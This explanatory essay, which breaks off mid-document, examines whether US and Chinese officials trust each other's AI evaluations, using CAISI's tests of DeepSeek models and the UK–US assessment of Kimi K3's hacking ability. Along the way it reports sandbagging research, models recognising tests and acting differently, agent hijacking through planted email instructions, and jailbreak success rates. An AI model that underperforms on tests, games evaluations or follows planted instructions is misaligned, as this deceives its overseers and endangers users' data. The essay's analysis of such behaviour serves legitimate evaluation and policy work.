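# Whether the United States and China accept each other's AI evaluations as evidence of risk

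## What an AI evaluation shows and why a rival may doubt it

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, and testers report the results as evidence about the model. Companies and government bodies in the United States and China, where most of the leading models come from, run these tests to learn whether a model could help someone break into a power company's network or make a biological weapon, and whether its built-in refusals would stop that person. Decisions about releasing a model often depend on the results. If the two governments wanted to limit a dangerous ability together, each would have to believe some of the other's findings. At present, each often gives the other's findings less weight because of who produced them or how, a habit known as discounting. Both prejudice and good reasoning contribute to it.

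Specialists in both countries agree that models need testing, but there is disagreement over whose results to believe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) calls evaluations a pillar of risk management. Its contributors include people from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as Alibaba, Huawei and Shanghai AI Laboratory. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (World Internet Conference, 2026), a Chinese-led report, asks for test results that are "comparable, interpretable and reviewable".

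### What the tests measure

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something. Testers might give a model access to a simulated company network and record how far it gets towards stealing a file. A safeguard evaluation tests whether the model refuses or resists harmful use. Testers might request the same theft in a hundred different wordings and count the refusals. A claim that a model is dangerous may rest on either kind of test. *FUSE* (2026), which proposes a framework for testing dangerous abilities, separates the two because either result alone can mislead. For example, a knowledge test would overstate the danger of a hypothetical model that knows a great deal of hazardous chemistry but always refuses to share it. If another model refused 97 requests out of 100, it would look safe on a refusal count but might still have given out three working recipes. The capability result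 matters more for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because whoever downloads the model can remove the refusals fairly easily.

A model's score on a capability test depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out the model's full ability through better prompts, software tools, more computing power or removal of refusals. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes and grades one company policy that promises to fine-tune the model (train it further on the task in question), connect it to whatever tools help most, and match the resources a real attacker would have. The graders gave that promise 75% and wanted to know, among other things, how much computing power the extra training would get.

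A capability score is therefore a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that breaks into the test network can break into similar networks, but a failure shows only that it failed with those prompts, tools and budget, and another team may succeed next month. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the predecessor of the 2026 document, states that existing tests cannot rule out a given harmful ability. The lower bound does not hold when a test inflates the score. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, point out that multiple-choice tests do this by letting models reach right answers through shortcuts. A model that saw the answers during training has likewise shown little more than memory.

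Safeguard tests are lopsided in a similar way. One successful trick proves that the refusals can fail, while a week of unsuccessful tricks proves only that those testers didn't find one that worked. In both kinds of test, then, a finding of danger is stronger evidence than a finding of safety, and a rival could in principle check it by repeating the test. But that requires the prompts and tools that worked, and the 2025 Singapore document includes a warning that methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities could be sensitive to share. The tester therefore has reason to withhold the material that would persuade a sceptic.

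*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety differs by about 5 to 20 percentage points between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a test. An American laboratory and a Chinese one could honestly report results that far apart for the same model if one used multiple-choice questions and the other open-ended ones.

A model, or the developer who prepares it, can cheat on a test by deliberately underperforming, which is called sandbagging. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) points out that if rules restrict capable models, a developer gains when its model appears less capable on the test. To study the problem, researchers train models to do badly on certain questions unless the prompt contains a secret phrase, so an outsider without the phrase sees a mediocre model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a contest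 in which one team prepares such models and another tries to tell them apart from harmless ones. In the noise-injection method, testers add random noise to the model's parameters and watch whether hidden ability appears. This requires access to the parameters, which a rival will not have unless the developer has released them.

A model may also behave differently under test, without any instruction from its maker, if it recognises that it is being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) explain in *EvalDetectBench* that a test is poor evidence of how a model behaves in use if the model acts one way for testers and another for users. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models showed almost no evaluation awareness until recently and are now close behind American ones. Apollo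 Research, an independent testing organisation, found so much of it in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it concluded its tests could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its makers intend.

Researchers have not settled how much it matters that models can recognise when they are being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls this evaluation awareness the "blind spot" of any test of behaviour, but also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' remarks about being in a test have little effect on what they do. Either way, anyone who dislikes a result now has a respectable reason to set it aside, since a model that passes may have behaved well because it recognised the test, and one that behaves badly in a contrived scenario may have taken the scenario for fiction.

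### Who does the testing

The main US government tester of AI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the federal government has adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI. Most of the agency's published tests carry the name CAISI.

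CAISI tests American models under voluntary agreements with their developers. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Executive Gov, a trade news site, reported that CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models. Developers frequently provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which greatly helps testers draw out the models' full capabilities. CAISI also tests Chinese models. The American companies also test their own models and publish many of the results.

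The agency's own statement of its mandate, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives a sceptic in Beijing plenty of grounds for doubt. Under that mandate, the agency is to assess "U.S. and adversary SI systems", look for "malign foreign influence" in the adversaries' products, and help "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards". Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a news report that the administration planned to move three of the agency's senior officials to the White House. None of this shows that the agency measures badly, but it does make the agency hard to present as a neutral laboratory.

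China has no single counterpart. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network launched in Paris in February 2025, presents itself abroad as the equivalent, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* lists eight member institutions. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers*, found that the association did not test models itself but that several members did. They name Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research academy with links to the government.

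CAICT has run a safety benchmark since April 2024. Its 2026 round covers coding models, AI smartphones and automated security testing by AI agents, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that Shanghai AI Laboratory has even used Inspect, the testing software of Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The Chinese tests range from whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals to whether it produces material that the government considers harmful to the national image. Singer and colleagues thought the quality of the tests was sometimes unclear. Chinese companies publish few safety results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found a published safety result for 31 of 857 models from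 nine leading companies. The companies may have tested others in private.

Access to models is also unequal. Chinese developers release the weights of many of their best models, so American testers can download them without permission. Most American frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, are closed, and Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access in China, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Chinese laboratories therefore mostly cannot check an American company's claims about its newest model.

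### Three responses and four suspicions

Suppose CAISI reports that a Chinese model completed 60 of the 100 steps in a simulated cyberattack (an invented figure). Whether China accepts the measurement, accepts it as evidence of risk, and acts on it are three separate questions. Chinese engineers may accept the measurement after running the test themselves and getting 58. Accepting it as evidence of risk also requires an argument that completing 60 steps in a practice network, perhaps one with no defenders, means the model could cause harm in a real one. Acting on it means changing policy, for example by delaying the next release or ordering power companies to patch their systems.

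A government can stop after any of these. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes Chinese regulators as still more concerned with politically sensitive content than with catastrophic misuse or AI that escapes human control. A regulator with those priorities could agree with every number in an American report on runaway AI and still not act on it. A government may also believe in a danger but do nothing, because taking a precaution that its rival does not take would put it at a disadvantage. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, describes that trade-off and also an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. A country can also act before it believes in a threat, for example by quietly patching its networks while its newspapers mock the danger.

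Readers who reject the measurement itself usually suspect a motive for distorting it. A company may overstate its own model's abilities because a model too dangerous to release sounds worth paying for, and its government may let the claim stand because it deters rivals. A developer may also understate its model's abilities by sandbagging (making the model underperform on tests) to avoid legal limits. When testing the other side's model, an evaluator may overstate the danger to justify bans and export controls, or understate the model's abilities to claim a lead for its own side.

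A single document can raise suspicions of the last two kinds. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published findings that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models", and that the risks grow as Chinese models become more capable. A common form of such extraction is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The committee's first recommendation is to build an American alternative. ABC News reported that China has accused the United States of trying to suppress Chinese companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry". A reader in Beijing will see both motives in the House findings, even though the findings may be true.

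Motives are easy to find, and because these four would bias results in opposite directions, a determined sceptic can explain away any result. The sceptic can dismiss a high score for a Chinese model as alarmism and a low one as condescension. Since no result could count against this kind of suspicion, it is more useful to ask how often this tester would have reported danger if there had been none.

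### How far a suspect report should move a reader

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 200 of 1,000 models have some dangerous ability, so before any test a reader gives each model a 20% chance of being dangerous. A neutral tester reports danger for 90% of the dangerous models and, by mistake, for 10% of the harmless ones. That makes 180 true alarms and 80 false ones. Since 180 of the 260 flagged models are dangerous, a report of danger should raise the reader's estimate from 20% to about 69%.

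A tester with a reason to find danger might catch the same 90% of dangerous models but also flag 60% of the harmless ones. That gives 180 true alarms and 480 false ones, so a reader's belief that a flagged model is dangerous should rise only to about 27%. A tester with a reason to hide danger might flag only 30% of the dangerous models and 1% of the harmless ones. That gives 60 true alarms and 8 false ones, so the reader's belief should rise to about 88%. The same arithmetic gives the probability that a model is dangerous after an all-clear.

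| Invented tester | Reports danger when it is real | Reports danger when it is not | Belief after "danger" | Belief after "no danger" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90% | 10% | 69% | 3% |
| Interested in finding danger | 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |
| Has reason to hide danger | 30% | 1% | 88% | 15% |

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, multiplies the starting odds by the ratio between the two reporting rates. The odds here start at 1 to 4. The neutral tester's ratio is 9, which raises them to 9 to 4, a probability of 69%. The interested tester's ratio is 1.5 and the reluctant tester's is 30.

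The interested tester is as good as the neutral one at finding real danger, so a reader can discount its report heavily without accusing anyone of incompetence. The report should still raise the reader's estimate that the model is dangerous. That estimate would stay at 20% only if the reader thought the tester flags harmless models as often as dangerous ones, which is a strong accusation that people make too casually. A second report from an ally with the same stake adds less than it seems to, because if the first was a false alarm, whatever caused it may well have caused the second.

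In practice, the reader has to estimate the 60% figure by guessing about another country's institutions. An American who puts it at 10% and a Chinese official who puts it at 60% will draw different conclusions from the same evaluation. Letting outsiders rerun the test, or attaching cryptographic or hardware proof of how it went, would reduce the guesswork. The reader's starting belief also matters. Someone who initially thought the danger 2% likely would reach only about 16% after the neutral tester's alarm, and could trust the measurement completely while still thinking the danger unlikely.

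Economists call a report from a tester with a stake in the response "cheap talk". In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied a sender who knows something and a receiver who must act on it, where the message affects the two sides only through the receiver's action. They showed that such messages can convey information, but less precisely as the two sides' interests diverge. In their example, the truth is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Suppose that number is how dangerous a model is, and the sender always wants a reaction 0.1 stronger than the receiver would choose. The receiver can't trust exact reports, because the sender would exaggerate every number. The sender can convey at most whether the danger is below or above 0.3. The receiver responds to "below" with a reaction of 0.15 and to "above" with 0.65, the midpoints of the two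 ranges. A sender who finds a danger of exactly 0.3 wants a reaction of 0.4, which is equally far from both, and so has no reason to prefer either report. Once the gap in interests reaches 0.25, the sender can convey nothing. Two governments that want very different reactions to the same danger should therefore expect to exchange coarse warnings at best, even if their reports give precise figures.

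Michael Spence described one solution in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Schooling can show an employer that a worker is able, even if it teaches nothing, as long as it costs able people less. In Spence's example, employers pay 2 to workers with enough schooling and 1 to everyone else. A unit of schooling costs a less able worker 1 and an able worker half that. If employers require between 1 and 2 units, the extra pay exceeds the cost of schooling only for able workers. Schooling is then a costly signal, and it works because the cost differs between the two groups. Expense alone would not distinguish an able worker from a bluffer who faced the same cost.

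A company that shelves a model it calls dangerous gives up sales. It loses less overall if the model really is dangerous, because releasing it might have brought lawsuits or worse. Shelving is therefore some evidence of danger, since a company with a harmless model would forgo the whole profit. The evidence is weaker if the company lacked the computing power to serve the model anyway, or can sell it privately to a few large customers.

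States had reason to doubt each other's claims before AI. James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that leaders know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals do not, and have reasons to misrepresent them, so they cannot reach a bargain both would prefer to fighting just by talking. Robert Jervis, in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), had distinguished signals, which a liar can send as easily as an honest state, from indices, which are evidence in themselves because they are hard to fake. A ministry's statement that a model can break into networks is a signal, while a break-in that the rival's engineers can repeat on their own machines is much closer to an index.

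When a tester that would rather hide danger reports it, the report is what lawyers call an admission against interest. American courts let in some second-hand statements on the ground that nobody would say something so damaging to themselves unless they believed it. In the invented example, this tester misses 70% of the dangerous models, so its all-clear should barely reassure a reader, but its report of danger should persuade a reader more than the neutral tester's would. By that reasoning, Washington should pay attention when a Chinese government laboratory reports that a Chinese model helps with weapons, and Beijing should pay attention when CAISI reports that an American model has done worse than a Chinese one.

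Two readers can do the arithmetic correctly and still disagree, because each must first decide what the tester's interest is. When an American company announces that its new model is dangerous, a reader who thinks the announcement invites regulation will treat it as an admission and put the probability that the model is dangerous near 88%. A reader who thinks such claims help sell the model and keep advanced chips out of China will treat the announcement as an advertisement and put the probability near 27%.

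## The American government's tests of DeepSeek models

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company that became widely known in January 2025, when it released R1, an open-weight model that performed well and cost little to train. The American government has tested DeepSeek's models several times since then. These tests are easier than most for a rival to check, because DeepSeek's engineers have the same weights as the American testers and can run many of the same benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models).

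Remler, who was leading AI diplomacy at the State Department at the time, recalls in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but that these first results sat unpublished for months while the Commerce Department's leaders were indecisive. In *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Remler (2026) counted only three published American assessments of Chinese models by June 2026 and complained that they had come out weeks or months after the technical work was finished.

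The delay weakens the published results as evidence, because readers who see only the tests that political appointees released can't judge the agency by its full record and have to wonder about the other tests. Remler attributes the delay to indecision rather than a wish to hide anything, but someone in Beijing has no way to tell which it was.

In July 2025 President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to study frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them. CAISI released its DeepSeek evaluation on 30 September. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". In the evaluation itself, CAISI expressly declined to claim that any model was superior in general.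 Its disclaimer, quoted by the trade news site MeriTalk, said that including models did not "assert their superiority over any other model", on any task or in general. CAISI also called the results preliminary and acknowledged that its measurements had known limitations.

### The 2025 tests

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, including public ones and private ones it had built with universities and other federal agencies. Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran the weights locally instead of sending questions to a company's online service. The DeepSeek results therefore describe the models alone, without any filters the company may add.

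CAISI repeated eight of the capability scores in December 2025, when it published a test of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Each score is the percentage of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | Field | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Cyber | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench | Cyber | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
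| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU | Knowledge | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
| GPQA | Science | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

The best American model beat V3.1 on every benchmark, by a little on knowledge and by a lot on cyber tasks. The word "dominates" is harder to defend, because V3.1 beat Opus 4 on three of the eight benchmarks and gpt-oss on six. Gpt-oss was the only American model in the comparison with downloadable weights, so a company that wanted to run a model on its own servers would have found V3.1 better on everything tested except cyber tasks.

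The most striking security result came from tests of agent hijacking. Agents are models that carry out tasks using tools such as email, and CAISI defines hijacking as an attacker planting instructions in material that the agent will read. For example, an agent asked to summarise the morning's messages might open one containing an instruction to forward the user's login codes. CAISI runs these tests in simulated workplaces with invented data and records whether the agent does what the attacker wants. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow the malicious instructions than agents running on the American frontier models.

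That ratio means little without the underlying rates, since 12% against 1% and 60% against 5% both produce it. Two sources report large differences in the rates. According to Ticong, R1 tried to send out login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that V3.1 wrote phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts, while the leading American model wrote none.

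Jailbreaking means using special wording to get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. CAISI used a common jailbreak to send the models overtly malicious requests. R1-0528 responded to 94% of them, and the American reference models responded to 8%. A criminal could remove an open-weight model's refusals anyway, so this result matters most to a business that offers the model to the public and relies on its refusals.

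On cost, CAISI found that one American model did similar work for 35% less on average than V3.1, across 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) names it as GPT-5 mini. DeepSeek's listed prices were low, but CAISI counted the whole cost of finishing a task, including retries and calls to software tools. (MeriTalk turned the figure round and wrote that DeepSeek cost 35% more. If the American model costs 35% less, DeepSeek costs about 54% more.)

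In the last group of tests, CAISI asked the models 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, and counted how often the answers matched misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party. According to Ticong, V3.1 matched them in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. A Chinese official could accept these measurements and still reject the claim that they show a risk. As Remler notes, China's 2023 rules require generative AI to "reflect socialist core values", so what CAISI reports as a danger is close to what a Chinese regulator requires.

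### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month gap

CAISI tested DeepSeek's next major model, V4 Pro, in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. By about that time, according to a news report relayed by Reuters, Lutnick had invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to help manage the agency.

CAISI judged V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's figures made the model look roughly equal to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI thought it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

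| Benchmark | Field | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated) |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench | Software | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
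| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| Overall score | All | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

V4 Pro scored higher than Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks and almost the same on a fifth. The wide gaps were on three benchmarks that DeepSeek's technical report did not feature: a set of hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond), a test of rewriting programs in another programming language (PortBench), and a set of abstract reasoning puzzles (ARC-AGI-2). DeepSeek's claim that V4 Pro is level with Opus 4.6 would seem quite reasonable based on the other six alone.

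To turn these results into one number, CAISI uses a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It treats the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. Each model has an unknown ability, θ, and each task an unknown difficulty, δ. CAISI assumes that the probability of success depends only on the difference between the two:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

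A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty therefore solves it half the time. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of successes and failures, which in this case covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks. It weights its five fields equally, and the benchmarks within each field equally. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a test of a model from another Chinese company, states that 400 points on the ability scale mean a tenfold change in the odds of solving a task.

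Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If Opus 4.6 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. V4 Pro scores 199 points lower, or about 200. If a 400-point gap divides the odds by 10, a 200-point gap divides them by the square root of 10, about 3.16. V4 Pro's odds are therefore 1 to 3.16, and it should solve the task about 24% of the time. The same gap makes less difference on easy tasks, so where Opus 4.6 succeeds 90% of the time, V4 Pro should succeed about 74% of the time. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of V4 Pro, so V4 Pro should solve only about 7% of the tasks that GPT-5.5 has an even chance of solving.

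CAISI calculates the lag in months from release dates. V4 Pro performs about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI also fits a trend line to each country's best models over time and finds that the best American models tend to lead by about the same interval. The lag depends on how fast American companies improve their models as well as on how good the Chinese model is. If American models had been improving twice as fast, the same gap in points would have equaled a lag of about four months.

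The formula also assumes that a more able model is more likely to succeed at every task, but the results in the table don't fit this assumption. V4 Pro is 199 points below Opus 4.6 overall but slightly ahead of it in mathematics, so the eight-month gap is an average over fields where the gap is much longer and fields where it has nearly closed. CAISI's later test of GLM-5.2 also found that the gap varied by field. GLM-5.2 matched an American model six months older overall, but on cyber tasks it matched one only four months older.

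An average like this also depends on the weights. On a plain average of the nine percentages, Opus 4.6 leads V4 Pro by about 5 points. If the five fields count equally, as they do in CAISI's method, the lead grows to about 8, because V4 Pro's strength in mathematics then counts once instead of three times. Equal weighting is sensible, since a model shouldn't gain from a tester's choice to include more mathematics contests. But two of the five fields then depend on a single V4 Pro result each, and CAISI estimated one of those, the cyber score, from a subset of the tasks.

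The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* disputed the trend more than the size of the gap. CAISI's chart shows American models pulling away. The Decoder, which thought the agency "likely has its own political agenda", pointed to an index from the company Artificial Analysis on which the gap has stayed roughly constant. The choice of scale alone can produce such a difference, so the two charts may conflict less than they seem to. Suppose one model solves 98% of a benchmark's tasks and another solves 99.5%. An index that averages percentages would show a gap of 1.5 points. If the tasks were equally hard, CAISI's scale would show a gap of more than 240 points, because the second model's odds of solving a task are about four times better. The two charts also use different benchmarks. I would not conclude from either that the American lead is widening without seeing the same benchmarks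 on both scales.

### Whether the objections hold

The fullest attack on the 2025 evaluation, Eric Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called it "a political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford has a stake of his own, since he builds open models with their refusals removed. One of his main points is that CAISI found no back doors or spyware in the weights, and that a model running on a user's own computer sends nothing to China. That is a good answer to the concern that the weights spy on users, but it does not address the hijacking result, where the attacker is whoever sent the email. An agent on a company's own server can still hand over the company's passwords.

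Hartford also objected to "secret benchmarks" that outsiders cannot reproduce. This is mostly wrong for V4 Pro's capability scores. Seven of the nine benchmarks are public, and the ARC Prize Foundation, a separate organisation, holds the semi-private reasoning puzzles. Only PortBench is CAISI's own. The gap would remain without it, since V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 points on the hacking puzzles, which are public. The objection is stronger against the security findings. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, the benchmarks for hijacking and for refusing cyber and biology requests were all private.

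CAISI keeps some tests private to stop their answers from leaking into a model's training data. It also says it committed to its list of benchmarks in advance and did not pick them based on their results. That rules out one kind of cheating, though a list chosen in advance can still favor one side's models.

Elicitation is a more serious worry, since clumsy prompts or poor tools could make a Chinese model look weak even if the tester was honest. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, it used a special prompt that the developer had recommended, without which the model's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower. With V4 Pro, CAISI followed DeepSeek's recommended settings and checked its set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond.

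That check is useful but narrow, because GPQA-Diamond consists of multiple-choice science questions, which a model can answer correctly even on a set-up that handles its tools badly. Two of the three widest gaps were on long tasks in which the model works as an agent. For those tasks, CAISI gave every model the same simple agent program and the same limit on the text it could process, which is fair but may not suit every model equally. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of prompts, agent software and limits of this kind. DeepSeek could test whether the set-up lowered its model's score by running the public hacking puzzles with its own agent software. A score near 46% would remove V4 Pro's deficit to Opus 4.6 on that benchmark, while a score near 32% would make the deficit hard to attribute to the American set-up.

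Hartford also complained that CAISI left out Llama, Mistral and other open models. Including them might have shown that weak safeguards are common to open models rather than peculiar to China. CAISI did test one open American model, gpt-oss, but one model is not enough to separate the effect of being Chinese from the effect of being open. Later evidence partly supports Hartford. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, which is both Chinese and open-weight, and none succeeded. Tailored attacks took longer to succeed against GLM-5.2 than against other open models, though not as long as against closed American ones. DeepSeek's weakness in 2025 therefore looks like something a developer can fix rather than a feature of Chinese models as such.

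CAISI has a mandate to look for vulnerabilities in "adversary" systems, yet it gave GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, a good mark on a kind of test that DeepSeek's models had failed badly. One favourable finding isn't enough to estimate how often the agency raises false alarms, but it does make it hard to argue that the agency would find fault with any Chinese model.

Hartford wrote that CAISI gave no method for its 2025 cost figure. But according to Daily Security Review, CAISI did explain why it had paired V3.1 with a smaller American model, and acknowledged the limits of the comparison. For V4 Pro, CAISI said it had excluded American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token (a short piece of text, the unit in which companies price their models), which left only GPT-5.4 mini. It then compared the cost of running the two models on tasks that both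 had solved.

On that measure, the Chinese model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The method favours whichever model fails more often, because it ignores money spent on failed attempts. CAISI also had to leave out two benchmarks, one because the cost method could not handle its scoring and the other because of a technical fault. Still, seven months after Lutnick's statement, the same agency reported that DeepSeek's model was usually cheaper. That finding deserves more trust than the 2025 one because, like an admission against interest, it does not favour the side reporting it.

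So a sceptical Chinese engineer has reason to accept much of what CAISI measured and can check much of the rest. But accurate measurements do not necessarily show a risk. CAISI ranked V4 Pro against American models without setting a level at which its hacking skill would become dangerous. Remler, who regards Chinese AI as a serious threat, criticises rankings for this reason and argues that Washington should ask what Chinese systems can already do rather than how far behind they are. An official in Beijing could accept the eight-month gap in full and conclude, contrary to Lutnick's intention, that if V4 Pro's hacking ability is a danger, the American models that scored higher are a greater one.

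## The British and American test of Kimi K3

CAISI ran the DeepSeek tests on its own, but in July 2026 itworked with UK AISI to test Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI had launched on 16 July. According to Remler, writing in Just Security, it was the first Chinese model to get a standalone assessment from UK AISI, whose published work had covered only American systems until 2026. Britain is a close ally of the United States, however, so readers in Beijing might question whether its involvement makes the findings more credible.

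### What the two institutes found

UK AISI and CAISI published the results on 23 July, a week after the launch, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of the tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets in turning each into a working attack. Models earn partial credit because the benchmark grades 16 separate abilities, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

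K3 scored 32% on the benchmark, and GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking, scored 24%. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) put the average for the top American models at 76.2%. The most serious outcome in the benchmark is full code execution, which lets an attacker take control of the target. K3 achieved it on none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20.

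The institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so the other nine averaged about step 15. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone gives it access and tells it to. They added that the simulated network has no defenders, does not penalise actions that would set off alarms, and was deliberately built with a route to the end of the attack.

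Their other finding concerned safeguards. K3's refusals did not prevent it from attempting any of this.

### The limits of the test

The institutes had only a week to test the model and called their results preliminary. They ran only a selection of their cyber tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported at the launch that Moonshot would not release the weights until 27 July, so the testers presumably had to use a copy on someone else's servers.

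The institutes placed K3 on the same kind of ability scale that CAISI had used for DeepSeek, but they had only its ExploitBench results to use. The other models' scores were all based on more tasks in more areas of hacking. K3's overall score therefore has a wider margin of error and depends on its skill with one piece of software.

Each attempt at the network attack also stopped at 100 million tokens. UK AISI has found in other work that raising such limits changes how capable a model appears, so step 17 is K3's result under this limit, which an attacker could exceed.

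Limited elicitation probably also lowered K3's results a little. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published earlier in July, covered GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The testers had not tuned their methods to those models, and they acknowledged that their set-up "likely slightly underestimates" what open-weight models can do. That remark was about the two older models, but it would be surprising if the testers had tuned their tools more carefully for K3, which they had had for only a week. They also could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task, a problem that better agent software might reduce.

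Most of these limits would lower K3's scores. I doubt they explain the gap, because a slight underestimate would not reduce 20 successes to zero.

The institutes also switched off the system-level safeguards on the closed American models. That is the right way to compare what the models can do, but it does not compare what a criminal could get out of them, because the public versions of the American models have those safeguards switched on.

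Any Chinese laboratory with enough computing power can now run K3 on ExploitBench and check whether it scores about 32%. The laboratory cannot check the American models' 76%, because Shen describes those models as unnamed, and outsiders cannot get versions without safeguards anyway. China therefore has to take the gap between the scores on trust.

### How much ten attempts can show

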